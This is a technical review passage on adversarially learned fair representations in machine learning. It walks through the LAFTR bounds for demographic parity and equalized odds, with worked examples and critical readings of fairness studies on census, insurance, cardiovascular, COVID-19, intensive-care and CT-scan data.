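*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method in which an impartial party prepares data for a vendor to use. Two of the researchers, Zemel and Pitassi, later worked on LAFTR. The 2013 method, which has no adversary, chooses a set of prototypes (typical points in the data) and describes each person only by the probability of belonging to each one. Training reduces the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype, along with the errors in reconstructing the person's features and in predicting the outcome.

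Zemel and colleagues tested their prototype-based representation on Adult, a set of US census records that many later papers also used, with gender as the sensitive attribute and income as the outcome. The probabilities of men and women belonging to any one prototype differed by at most 0.27 percentage points. They then used the same representation to predict age, which was not used in training. Compared with predictions from the original data, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions fell by more than 97%. Prototypes describe a person only coarsely, and the researchers named richer representations as a goal for future work.

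The adversary came from research on dataset shift, in which a model is used on data that differ from its training data. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes this origin and gives the example of a cancer model trained on American pathology slides that misdiagnoses Turkish patients, partly because the laboratories stain tissue differently.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) addressed dataset shift by attaching two classifiers to a network's internal representation. One predicted the label, and the other predicted the domain, meaning which of two data sources an example came from. During training, each classifier normally sends the network a signal showing how to change the representation to reduce that classifier's error. Ganin and colleagues reversed the sign of the domain classifier's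 signal, so the domain classifier learned to tell the two sources apart while the representation changed to prevent it.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained the adversary to predict a sensitive attribute instead of the data source. Their model had an encoder, a decoder, a predictor and an adversary, a general design that Madras and colleagues credit to them. They compared it with the prototype method on Adult and on about 100,000 US hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient was white. They scored each model by its accuracy minus a penalty for unequal rates of positive predictions. The adversarial model scored better at every penalty size they tried, although its advantage on the hospital data was not statistically significant for the largest penalties.

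Edwards and Storkey also described the main practical difficulty, which is that the encoder gets only a weak signal about how to improve if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one if the adversary is too bad. They tried pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes helped.

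LAFTR kept this design but changed the adversary's score. Madras and colleagues derived a separate score for each fairness criterion, each meant to limit how unfair any later model could be.

### The bound for demographic parity

Let h(Z) = 1 mean that the adversary guesses group 1, and h(Z) = 0 that it guesses group 0. Write E₀ for the average over patients in group 0 and E₁ for the average over patients in group 1. The score for demographic parity is

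L_Adv(h) = E₀[1 − h] + E₁[h] − 1

The first term is the share of group 0 that the adversary identifies correctly, and the second is the same share for group 1. An adversary that is always right scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. One that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and one that gives the same answer for everybody also scores 0.

Now take any classifier g that makes a yes-or-no prediction from Z. Its parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions:

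gap(g) = |E₀[g] − E₁[g]|

Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's score is at least as large as this gap, for every g. The proof turns the classifier into an adversary. Suppose that g makes positive predictions more often in group 0. Let the adversary guess group 0 whenever g predicts positive, and group 1 otherwise, so that h = 1 − g. Its score is then

E₀[g] + E₁[1 − g] − 1 = E₀[g] − E₁[g] = gap(g)

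If g instead predicts positive more often in group 1, the adversary h = g gives the same result. So for every classifier there is an adversary whose score equals the classifier's parity gap. The best adversary scores at least this high, which proves the claim.

The bound is also exact, because a vendor who uses the best adversary's guesses as predictions gets a parity gap equal to that adversary's score. That score is therefore the largest gap any vendor could produce, and an encoder that lowers it restricts both indifferent and adversarial vendors.

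Edwards and Storkey had already proved much the same inequality using the H-divergence, which is twice the largest difference between two groups that any classifier in a chosen family can detect. Half the H-divergence bounds the parity gap of every classifier in that family. But they, like Ganin and colleagues, trained their adversary with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, while LAFTR trains its adversary directly on the quantity in the bound.

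### A worked example

Suppose Z can only be "high" or "low", and it is "high" for 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. An adversary can then follow only four rules.

| Adversary's rule | Group 0 identified correctly | Group 1 identified correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High means group 0, low means group 1 | 70% | 60% | 0.3 |
| High means group 1, low means group 0 | 30% | 40% | −0.3 |
| Always group 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
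| Always group 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The best score is 0.3, so no classifier built on Z can have a parity gap of more than 30 percentage points. A vendor who predicts "positive" for high values reaches this limit, with positive predictions for 70% of one group and 40% of the other. Predicting "positive" for low values gives 30% and 60%, the same gap in the other direction. A vendor who predicts "positive" at random for some patients gets a smaller gap.

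A guarantee that the gap is at most 30 points is weak, but training also uses the score to improve the encoder. If further training moved the shares to 56% and 54%, the best score would fall to 0.02, and no vendor could produce a gap of more than two points.

Now let group 0 make up 90% of the data. Of 1,000 patients, 900 are in group 0 and 100 in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Share in group 1 |
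|---|---|---|---|
| High | 630 | 40 | 6% |
| Low | 270 | 60 | 18% |

An adversary that minimises cross-entropy learns the shares in the last column. Both are below one half, so if it guesses the more likely group, it answers "group 0" for every patient. This classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly but detects no difference between the groups, so its score is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The best rule from the previous table classifies only 630 + 60 = 690 patients correctly, so a loss that averages over all patients favours the rule that always answers "group 0". LAFTR's score averages within each group first, which gives the small group as much weight as the large one, and the best rule scores 0.3. In a similar example by Madras and colleagues, where 5% of the people are in the smaller group, the corresponding scores are 0 and 0.37.

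The comparison depends on the cut-off at one half, which makes cross-entropy look somewhat worse than it is. During training, the encoder responds to the adversary's probabilities, and 6% and 18% are different even though both are below the cut-off. In this example, using Z lowers the adversary's average cross-entropy from 0.325 to 0.308, so the encoder still has an incentive to hide the group. That incentive is weaker than it would be with groups of equal size, where the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.647.

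The two losses are also equivalent as tests of perfect hiding. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the best possible cross-entropy adversary does no better than one that knows only the group sizes, the adversary's input is independent of the group. The choice of loss therefore matters when hiding is incomplete, and most when one group is small, as minority groups in patient data often are.

### The bound for equalized odds

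Equalized odds compares patients who have the same outcome, so the adversary for this criterion receives Y as well as Z. Write E₁₀ for the average over patients in group 1 with outcome 0, and so on, with the group first and the outcome second. The equalized odds gap of a classifier is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates:

gap(g) = |E₀₀[g] − E₁₀[g]| + |E₀₁[1 − g] − E₁₁[1 − g]|

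The adversary's score is

L_Adv(h) = E₀₀[1 − h] + E₁₀[h] + E₀₁[1 − h] + E₁₁[h] − 2

It is the demographic parity score for patients with outcome 0 plus the same score for patients with outcome 1.

The proof by Madras and colleagues again builds an adversary from the classifier. Because the adversary knows Y, it can use one rule for patients with outcome 0 and another for patients with outcome 1. Suppose that g makes more false positive errors in group 0. For patients with outcome 0, the adversary uses h = 1 − g and gains

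E₀₀[g] + E₁₀[1 − g] − 1 = E₀₀[g] − E₁₀[g]

which is the difference in false positive rates. Suppose that g also makes more false negative errors in group 0. For patients with outcome 1, the adversary uses h = g and gains

E₀₁[1 − g] + E₁₁[g] − 1 = E₀₁[1 − g] − E₁₁[1 − g]

which is the difference in false negative rates. If either difference runs the other way, the adversary swaps the rule for those patients. Its total score equals the equalized odds gap, and the best adversary scores at least as much. The last lines of the printed proof contain a slip, with E₀₁[h] where E₀₁[1 − h] should stand, but the result is correct.

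The same representation can be fair by one score and unfair by the other. In the worked example, suppose that 75% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1 have a disease, and that in both groups, 90% of the patients with the disease and 10% of those without it have the value "high". As before, 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 then have the value "high", so the adversary for demographic parity still scores 0.3. The adversary for equalized odds scores 0, because Z gives no further information about the group when the adversary also receives the patient's disease status.

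When training brings the demographic parity score to zero, the representation has the same distribution in every group (marginal invariance). When it brings the equalized odds score to zero, the representation has the same distribution in every group among patients with the same outcome (class-conditional invariance).

Class-conditional invariance depends on the recorded outcome. If doctors recorded sick patients from one group as healthy, the adversary receives the wrong label for them, and the bound applies to error rates measured against the faulty records.

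### Why the adversary receives the representation

Zhang and colleagues developed their method at about the same time as LAFTR. Their adversary receives only the model's prediction and, for equalized odds, the true outcome. A very simple adversary may be enough. Before each update to the predictor, they remove any part of the change that would help the adversary, then add a change that increases the adversary's error.

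On the Adult dataset, the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the fairness criterion was equalized odds between women and men. The method lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% and made the two groups' error rates almost equal.

| | Women, ordinary training | Women, with adversary | Men, ordinary training | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
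| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between women and men are small enough to be due to chance. But the false negative rates became similar because the model missed more high-earning men, while it missed almost as many high-earning women as before. A model can satisfy equalized odds either by making fewer errors on the worse-off group or by making more errors on the better-off group.

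An adversary that receives only the prediction is enough for an organisation that builds and runs its own model, but not for a data owner. The adversaries in both proofs above used only the classifier's prediction, the group and, for equalized odds, the outcome. Madras and colleagues point out that an optimal adversary limited to these inputs measures the gap of only the classifier being trained. Using it would be equivalent to adding that gap to the training objective as a penalty, which other researchers had already done.

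Suppose Z consists of two numbers. The first predicts the disease equally well in both groups, and the second is the patient's group. If the classifier uses only the first number, its predictions reveal nothing about the group beyond what the disease status reveals, and an adversary that receives only the predictions will find no problem. If the owner then releases Z, a vendor who trains a new classifier on it can read the patient's group from the second number. An adversary that receives Z would have found the group during training.

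Madras and colleagues also compared the two designs on health insurance records. Classifiers for new tasks were fairer on average with LAFTR's representation than with one trained against an output-only adversary.

In *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2020), Oneto, Donini and colleagues agree that fairness should apply to the representation Z, because demographic parity in Z carries over to every model built on it. But they argue that adversarial methods do not achieve this directly, because they only make a model that predicts the group guess at random, without actually constraining Z.

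The criticism applies to training, in which the encoder faces one particular adversary at a time, but not to the proofs. If every possible adversary can only guess at random, the two groups have the same distribution of Z. Oneto and colleagues instead constrain Z directly, requiring the average of every number in the representation to be the same in both groups. This constraint is easier to optimise but weaker than demographic parity. Two groups can have the same average and very different spreads, and a vendor with a nonlinear model could use that difference to tell them apart. Oneto and colleagues call their constraint a "crude approximation" that works well in practice.

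### What the guarantee assumes

The bounds hold for the best possible adversary, but the one that training produces may be far from the best. Suppose that the adversary in the worked example has learned nothing and always answers "group 0". Its score is 0, but a vendor can still produce a gap of 30 points. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a weak adversary leads the owner to underestimate what an adversarial vendor could do.

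In Edwards and Storkey's version of the theorem, the bound covers only the classifiers in the family that the adversary searches. If the adversary is the best of all small networks, the guarantee applies only to small networks, and a vendor with a larger network may find information that the adversary missed. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) gives the same warning about its own method and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

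*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) reports an experiment that trained an encoder against an adversary, then trained a new network of the same design as the adversary to infer sensitive attributes from the encoder's representations. The new network was less accurate than it was on representations trained without an adversary, but accuracy on the main task fell too. The paper also introduced a technique that transforms such representations to make the sensitive attributes easier to infer. The original adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence that the attributes are hidden, and anyone checking a representation should train new and stronger adversaries on it after the encoder is finished.

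The proofs also assume that A has two values, while race and age have more. An owner who merges those values into two groups gets no guarantee about differences within each group. In the hospital data that Edwards and Storkey used, an encoder could hide whether a patient was white and still reveal whether a non-white patient was Black or Asian. However, *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) trains adversaries for attributes with several categories and for continuous ones, and Zhang and colleagues' proof of independence also covers continuous attributes.

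The population must also stay the same, because the scores depend on how Z is distributed in each group among the owner's patients. If another hospital uses the owner's encoder, and 80% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 there have the value "high", the largest possible gap is 50 points, and the 0.3 from the original data no longer applies. Even at the same hospital, the adversary's score is computed from a sample, so it is only an estimate of the score for all patients.

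Finally, the theorem covers only classifiers that take Z as their sole input. A vendor who can link the released data to names, postcodes or the original records can recover the group from those.

### Results on the Adult census data

Madras and colleagues first tested LAFTR on Adult, a dataset of more than 40,000 rows from the 1994 US census, with gender as the sensitive attribute and an income above $50,000 as the outcome. To imitate the arrangement between owner and vendor, they trained the encoder, froze it, and then trained a new classifier on its representations of data that the encoder had not seen. They gave the new classifier no fairness term, as a vendor indifferent to fairness would.

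They trained encoders with three adversary scores, one each for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is a weaker form of equalized odds that requires only one of the two error rates to be equal. For each score, they varied γ from 0.1 to 4, ran seven classifiers at each setting, and took the median. They then plotted accuracy against unfairness, keeping only the settings that no other setting beat on both.

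When unfairness was small, the score designed for a given criterion tended to give the highest accuracy on that criterion. For demographic parity, LAFTR's score also tended to do better in this range than the cross-entropy loss of Edwards and Storkey. Madras and colleagues wrote in their 2018 conference slides that the method "seems to work best for fairest solutions". The improvements were uneven at higher levels of unfairness, which they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

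The differences in accuracy are also small. The plots cover accuracies of roughly 80% to 85% for demographic parity but only about 84% to 85% for equalized odds, so on equalized odds the best-matched score can gain at most about one percentage point over the others. The curves leave out the settings that did worse, so they show less instability than an owner choosing γ would encounter.

The test was also an easy one for the guarantee. On Adult, the adversary had one hidden layer of eight units, while the classifier that played the vendor had one hidden layer of four, so the vendor was weaker than the adversary that the encoder had trained against. The results show that the representations restrain a vendor of this kind, but the experiment did not include a vendor with a much larger network.

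Zhang and colleagues describe their method as "hard to get right and often touchy", because training quickly diverges with the wrong settings. At first, their models often came closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they were aiming for, and they had to increase the adversary's influence gradually during training to correct this. Madras and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which loss made training stable in the two versions of their LAFTR paper. In the preprint, they report using cross-entropy for the classifier in all experiments because other losses were unstable, but in the conference version they report using absolute error for the same reason. Absolute error, the basis of the adversary's score, can be hard to optimise, and they left open which loss an adversary should use.

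## Tests of adversarial fairness on patient records

In the Adult experiment, the vendor predicted the same outcome that the data owner had used to train the encoder. A hospital group that releases patient data often will not know what its buyers want to predict. Madras and colleagues tested LAFTR in that situation on insurance records, and other researchers have since used adversaries in models of heart disease, COVID-19, intensive care and lung cancer. Most of these later studies measured only how far error rates differed between groups. A few also trained a new model, called a probe, to try to recover the sensitive attribute from the finished representation.

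### Insurance claims in the Heritage Health data

The Heritage Health dataset contains insurance claims and physician records for over 60,000 patients, including laboratory tests and prescriptions. Madras and colleagues chose age as the sensitive attribute and split it at 70. They trained the encoder using the Charlson index as the label, reduced to two values, zero and above zero. The index uses a patient's illnesses to estimate their risk of dying in the next several years.

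They trained the encoder against the adversary for equalized odds, which receives the label, here the Charlson index, along with the representation. They set α to 0, which removed the classifier from the objective, because this worked better in practice, and they kept the decoder with β = 1. The Charlson index therefore influenced the encoder only through the adversary.

As in the Adult experiment, Madras and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained new classifiers on its representations. Each classifier predicted whether a patient had filed a claim that year in one category of medical condition. They used the ten most common of the 46 categories, each of which covered between 9% and 60% of patients.

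The table gives the equalized odds gap between the age groups for each category. The baselines for LAFTR were a network trained directly on the original data and three other representations, all trained to predict the Charlson index. One came from ordinary training, one from training with a penalty for unfairness, and one from training against an adversary that received only the prediction and the label.

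| Claim category | LAFTR | Original data | Output-only adversary | Fairness penalty | Ordinary representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 0.281 | 0.362 | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.370 |
| METAB3 | 0.439 | 0.510 | 0.478 | 0.436 | 0.579 |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.188 | 0.280 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.323 |
| NEUMENT | 0.199 | 0.419 | 0.450 | 0.332 | 0.419 |
| RESPR4 | 0.051 | 0.181 | 0.091 | 0.223 | 0.160 |
| MISCHRT | 0.095 | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.171 | 0.213 |
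| SKNAUT | 0.155 | 0.324 | 0.315 | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| GIBLEED | 0.110 | 0.189 | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.176 |
| INFEC4 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| TRAUMA | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Average | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.249 | 0.232 | 0.244 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap in seven of the ten categories, although its lead on TRAUMA was only 0.001. Its average gap was 39% smaller than that of the network trained on the original data. Madras and colleagues put the average improvement at about 20%, which is less than their own figures imply. The other three representations were hardly fairer than the original data. LAFTR was slightly less accurate than the other models.

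The theorem does not cover these gains, so they are an experimental finding. It limits the gap among patients with the same Charlson label, while the vendors' error rates are compared among patients with the same claim status. The gap also remained large in some categories, such as METAB3, where it was 0.439. That could mean, for example, a difference of 22 percentage points in each of the two error rates. The vendor's network was again smaller than the adversary, with half as many hidden units.

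Madras and colleagues also trained a fresh probe to recover the age group. Guessing the larger group every time would give the right answer for about 74% of patients. The probe was right for 78.7% with the ordinary representation and 76.1% with LAFTR's, so LAFTR removed roughly half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage is compatible with equalized odds, which allows a representation to reveal as much about age as the Charlson index itself does. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure when one group is this large, as in the earlier example with a 90% majority.

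The statistical distance between the two groups' representations was 0.011 for ordinary training, 0.000027 for LAFTR and 0.000034 for a version of the output-only adversary. The last two are almost equal, yet the probe recovered age from the output-only version as often as from the ordinary representation. A small distance between groups is therefore not enough to show that a representation hides the attribute.

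Prescriptions are among the features in X, but LAFTR has no treatment variable, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding age corrects for the effect of age on treatment. The labels do depend on care, because a patient has a claim for a condition only if they saw a doctor who recorded it.

### Cardiovascular risk

US doctors use a risk calculator called the Pooled Cohort Equations to help decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs such as statins. It overestimates risk for some groups and underestimates it for others. In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2018) tried to train a risk model that spreads its errors more evenly across groups. They used the records of 250,509 Stanford patients aged 40 or over, 3,388 of whom later had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary heart disease.

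Pfohl and colleagues trained one ordinary network and three adversarial ones, which aimed at equalized odds for race (six groups), gender and age (four groups). The adversary received only the predicted risk and the true outcome, so the network could still encode the attribute internally, and they did not train a new classifier to check whether it did.

To compare more than two groups, they divided the standard deviation of the groups' error rates by the mean. They counted a patient as high-risk if the predicted risk was above 7.5%, the level at which guidelines recommend statins.

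| Attribute | Spread of false negative rates | Spread of false positive rates | AUROC for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.267 → 0.044 | 0.451 → 0.563 | 0.773 → 0.742 |
| Gender | 0.118 → 0.007 | 0.477 → 0.231 | 0.773 → 0.743 |
| Age | 0.347 → 0.043 | 0.927 → 0.522 | 0.773 → 0.694 |

The spread shrank in five of the six comparisons but grew for false positives across races. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that patients of unknown race, whose predictions differed from everyone else's, partly explain the difficulty with race. Because the measure of spread divides by the mean, it falls when a model misses more cases in every group, even if the differences between groups stay the same.

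The change in AUROC varied by group. Among Black patients, who had the highest rate of disease of any racial group, it fell from 0.785 to 0.740, while among Hispanic patients it rose from 0.721 to 0.724. With age as the protected attribute, AUROC fell by 0.079 over all patients but by no more than 0.037 within any age band. Disease was more than six times as common in the oldest band as in the youngest, so the ordinary model owed much of its performance to ranking older patients above younger ones. The adversary discouraged this ranking.

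Pfohl and colleagues also report slightly better calibration, based on a drop in the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome) from 0.0143 to between 0.0136 and 0.0138. This is weak evidence, because only 1.35% of patients had the outcome, and a model that gave every patient a risk of 1.35% would score about 0.0133.

Pfohl and colleagues excluded anyone prescribed a cholesterol-lowering drug in the previous five years, but doctors could still put patients who seemed at risk on statins during follow-up, which averaged 2.9 years. The label therefore depended on treatment, the same problem QRISK3 has. They acknowledge that health records alone are not enough to model what happens after a doctor sees a risk score.

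### A comparison across 25 prediction problems

Two of the same researchers later studied whether fairness usually reduces accuracy in clinical models. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) replaced the adversary with a penalty in the training objective for differences between the groups' predictions. This serves the same purpose as an output-only adversary and is easier to train. Their three databases held hospital admissions for 198,644 patients at Stanford, insurance claims for 8,074,571 patients, and intensive-care records for 26,170 patients. They combined these with several outcomes and with race, sex and age to get 25 prediction problems, and tried six penalties at ten strengths on each.

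Penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity lowered performance within every group, with few exceptions, and stronger penalties lowered it more. They also generally worsened calibration, which had been good in each group without them. Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects, and some hardly changed performance. One raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 in the model for readmission within 30 days, where the other groups had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.80 without the penalty.

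Penalising unfairness did not always reduce it. When Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah penalised unequal opportunity between the sexes in the readmission model, the strongest penalty increased the measured violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069. They caution that a method that sets a firm limit on unfairness instead of penalising it might lose less performance.

The outcomes included length of stay and readmission, which partly reflect doctors' decisions about when to discharge a patient. A model can predict such outcomes equally accurately for two groups and still reproduce unequal discharge practices. The researchers concluded that such fairness criteria are insufficient for health equity and may work against it, and that developers should sometimes not use a model at all.

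### COVID-19 screening in four hospital groups

Early in the pandemic, laboratory tests took hours to confirm COVID-19. Yang and colleagues trained a network to detect the disease from the blood tests and vital signs that emergency departments routinely collect. They also trained an adversary to predict each patient's ethnicity from the network's prediction and the patient's true COVID-19 status. The training data from Oxford consisted of 114,957 visits from before the pandemic and 701 patients who tested positive in its first wave.

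The researchers tested the model on 72,223 patients at four NHS trusts, which run groups of hospitals. They measured unfairness as the standard deviations of the true positive rate and the false positive rate across ethnic groups. If both were zero, the model would satisfy equalized odds.

| Trust | Patients with COVID-19 | Spread of true positive rates | Spread of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
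| Oxford (second wave) | 2,012 | 0.0387 → 0.0224 | 0.0574 → 0.0539 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 0.0490 → 0.0480 | 0.0361 → 0.0361 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 0.0985 → 0.0975 | 0.0510 → 0.0387 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 0.0964 → 0.0954 | 0.1039 → 0.0970 |

At Oxford, the spread of true positive rates fell by 42%. At the other three trusts, which are the better test because the model had not trained on their patients, it fell by only 0.001. Yang and colleagues call the improvement demonstrable but give no confidence intervals for the spreads, and the ethnic groups are very small. Bedfordshire had 36 Black patients. If they had COVID-19 as often as the trust's other patients, only about four of them had it. Detecting one more or one fewer case would change that group's true positive rate by about 25 percentage points, so a change of 0.001 in the spread is far too small to interpret. On the same assumption,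 even Oxford's 51 Chinese patients included only four or five cases.

The adversary reduced accuracy little, if at all. AUROC rose slightly at Oxford, stayed at 0.894 at Bedfordshire, and fell by 0.003 at Birmingham and 0.010 at Portsmouth. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues pooled the data from all four trusts and trained the adversary to predict each patient's trust instead of their ethnicity. The spread of true positive rates across trusts fell from 0.0200 to 0.0173, and AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.902.

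A virus test result depends less on past treatment than a record of death or readmission does. But the available results still depend on who gets tested, and hospitals did not test everybody in the first wave. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in training by taking all their negative examples from before the pandemic.

Their adversary, like the one in the cardiovascular study, received only the prediction and the label, and they did not probe the network's internal representation. Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, used data from the same four trusts but instead attached adversaries for age, gender and ethnicity to a hidden layer of the network. They then trained a separate attacker to recover these attributes from the representation, and would call the model private only if the attacker did no better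 than always guessing the largest group. They aimed to protect patients' privacy, not to equalise error rates, and they report that adversarial training did not make the model generalise less well to other hospitals.

### Intensive care and addiction treatment

Newer studies often use adversarial training as a baseline for testing another method. In *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the records of 33,721 intensive-care patients. Their model, FAME, combines demographic data, clinical measurements and doctors' notes, and gives more weight to those that produce smaller differences in error between groups. They compared it with adversarial training and with a simpler method that leaves out the demographic data.

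The table shows AUROC and the average difference in error rates between groups, in percentage points, over ethnicity, age and type of insurance. The first column gives results for a version of the paper's model that weights the three types of data equally.

| Prediction | Equal weights | No demographic data | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.93, gap 6.9 | 0.90, gap 5.8 | 0.93, gap 9.9 |
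| Stay of seven days or more | 0.96, gap 4.0 | 0.98, gap 2.8 | 0.96, gap 5.7 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.83, gap 6.9 | 0.78, gap 2.6 | 0.84, gap 15.7 |

The adversarially trained model had the largest gap on all three tasks, and the model trained without demographic data had the smallest. This is surprising, since Xu and colleagues call omitting a sensitive attribute ineffective. Omitting the data may have reduced the gaps partly by making the model worse, as AUROC fell on two of the three tasks.

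This comparison deserves limited weight for two reasons. Hooman and colleagues were promoting a rival to the adversary, and an adversary that is hard to train can easily perform worse than it should in someone else's experiment. FAME also had an AUROC of 1.00 for predicting a long stay from the first 24 hours of data. Perfect prediction of such an uncertain outcome is implausible and suggests that some feature revealed the length of stay.

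One of the labels, mechanical ventilation, is itself a treatment. Doctors decide who receives it, so equal error rates only mean that the model predicts their decisions equally well for each group. The label also counted oxygen therapy, and 90% of patients were labeled positive. The other two labels depend on treatment too, because care affects both survival and length of stay.

Patients belong to several groups at once, and making a model fairer for one attribute can make it less fair for another. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, tested this on 10,673 records from an addiction treatment provider and 9,349 from intensive-care patients with sepsis. For both race (Caucasian or not) and sex, they averaged the differences between the two groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. The adversary received only the predicted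 outcome.

| Dataset and attribute given to the adversary | Race gap | Sex gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction treatment, none | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.864 |
| Addiction treatment, race | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.864 |
| Addiction treatment, sex | 0.061 | 0.039 | 0.860 |
| Sepsis, none | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.747 |
| Sepsis, race | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.731 |
| Sepsis, sex | 0.086 | 0.025 | 0.747 |

In both datasets, training against an adversary for race widened the gap between the sexes, and training against one for sex widened the gap between races. Two non-adversarial methods in the same study also showed this pattern on the addiction data, so the adversary is probably not the cause. Training against an adversary for both attributes narrowed both gaps in the addiction data, but in the sepsis data the sex gap was still slightly larger than without an adversary.

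These differences are small. The addiction dataset contained 183 non-Caucasian patients who did not complete treatment, so a 20% test set would include about 37 of them. One more correct prediction among those 37 changes the race gap by about 0.014, more than the improvement from 0.051 to 0.040. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, found a similar problem in two published clinical models, one for bleeding in people who take a common type of antidepressant and one for stroke. Gaps looked larger when they combined race and gender, but most were no larger than one would expect if group membership were random.

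Wang and Yang did not run a probe. Their model was a logistic regression, which has no internal representation to examine. Both labels depend on care. Failure to complete addiction treatment describes the course of the treatment, and may reflect how well a programme served a patient as much as the patient's own characteristics.

Researchers have also applied adversaries to demographic parity. The software library *FairHealth* (2026) includes an example that uses 4,367 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It measures disparate impact, the positive prediction rate of one sex divided by that of the other. An adversary raised this ratio from 0.23 to 0.71, with an AUROC of 0.847. The ratio is still below 0.80, the usual threshold for acceptable disparity, and the example includes no probe. A ratio of 1 is also not the right target if heart disease is more common in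 one sex.

*FairITR* (2026) includes treatment as a variable and trains a network to recommend one of several treatments to each patient. The adversary tries to predict the sensitive attribute from a hidden layer of the network. The paper proves that if training reaches the best possible solution, the recommendations are independent of the attribute. This is demographic parity for treatment decisions, which is desirable only if the groups need each treatment equally often.

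### Embeddings of CT scans

Hospitals increasingly use foundation models, which are large networks trained on unlabelled data. These models turn a scan into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that can be used for many tasks. The embedding is a representation, and its user is in the position of LAFTR's vendor. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to embeddings of 1,408 numbers from a model for CT scans. The scans came from 12,498 patients in a lung cancer screening trial. A second encoder was trained to turn each embedding into 500 numbers while adversaries tried to predict age and sex, and a decoder then rebuilt an embedding from those numbers.

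Zheng and colleagues tested the embeddings with a fresh linear probe. Before the adversarial training, the probe identified a patient's sex almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Afterwards its AUROC was 0.669, still clearly better than guessing. Its average error in predicting age rose from 2.7 years to 4.2. Ages in the trial had a standard deviation of about 5 years, so a model that gave everyone the average age would be off by roughly 4 years. The new embeddings therefore hide age almost completely from a linear probe, but they still contain some information about sex. A neural network might recover more of both, and the researchers did not try to hide race.

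They claim that the method eliminates demographic information without harming cancer prediction, but their own comparison of encoders of different sizes shows a trade-off.

| Numbers in the representation | AUROC for sex | AUROC for cancer within one year | AUROC for cancer within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.572 | 0.536 |
| 100 | 0.581 | 0.732 | 0.671 |
| 300 | 0.644 | 0.853 | 0.793 |
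| 500 | 0.669 | 0.897 | 0.856 |
| 700 | 0.691 | 0.952 | 0.887 |

When the representation had only 10 numbers, the probe could hardly predict sex, but cancer prediction was also close to guessing. Every increase in size that improved cancer prediction made sex at least as easy to recover. This is partly because 10 numbers can hold little information of either kind. Zheng and colleagues chose a size of 500 as a compromise. They report choosing it on a separate tuning set, but the probe's results for sex and age in that comparison are identical to the final test results, so the test may not have been independent.

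The difference in true positive rates for cancer narrowed between the sexes and between age groups. The labels depend less on treatment than those in the intensive-care studies, because they record whether a person was diagnosed with lung cancer within one or two years. They do depend on follow-up, since a person who misses later scans may have an undiagnosed cancer.

In a final experiment, Zheng and colleagues simulated biased records by reversing the cancer labels of a growing share of the men in the training data, while leaving the women's labels unchanged. With the original embeddings, the difference in true positive rates between the sexes rose to almost 1 when all the men's labels were wrong. With the new embeddings, it never exceeded 0.046, presumably because a model that cannot easily recognise men cannot learn a separate rule for them. However, a small gap does not mean that the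 predictions were good, since a model that learned from the wrong labels and then missed most cancers in both sexes would also have a small gap.

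## Removing a known confounder from medical images

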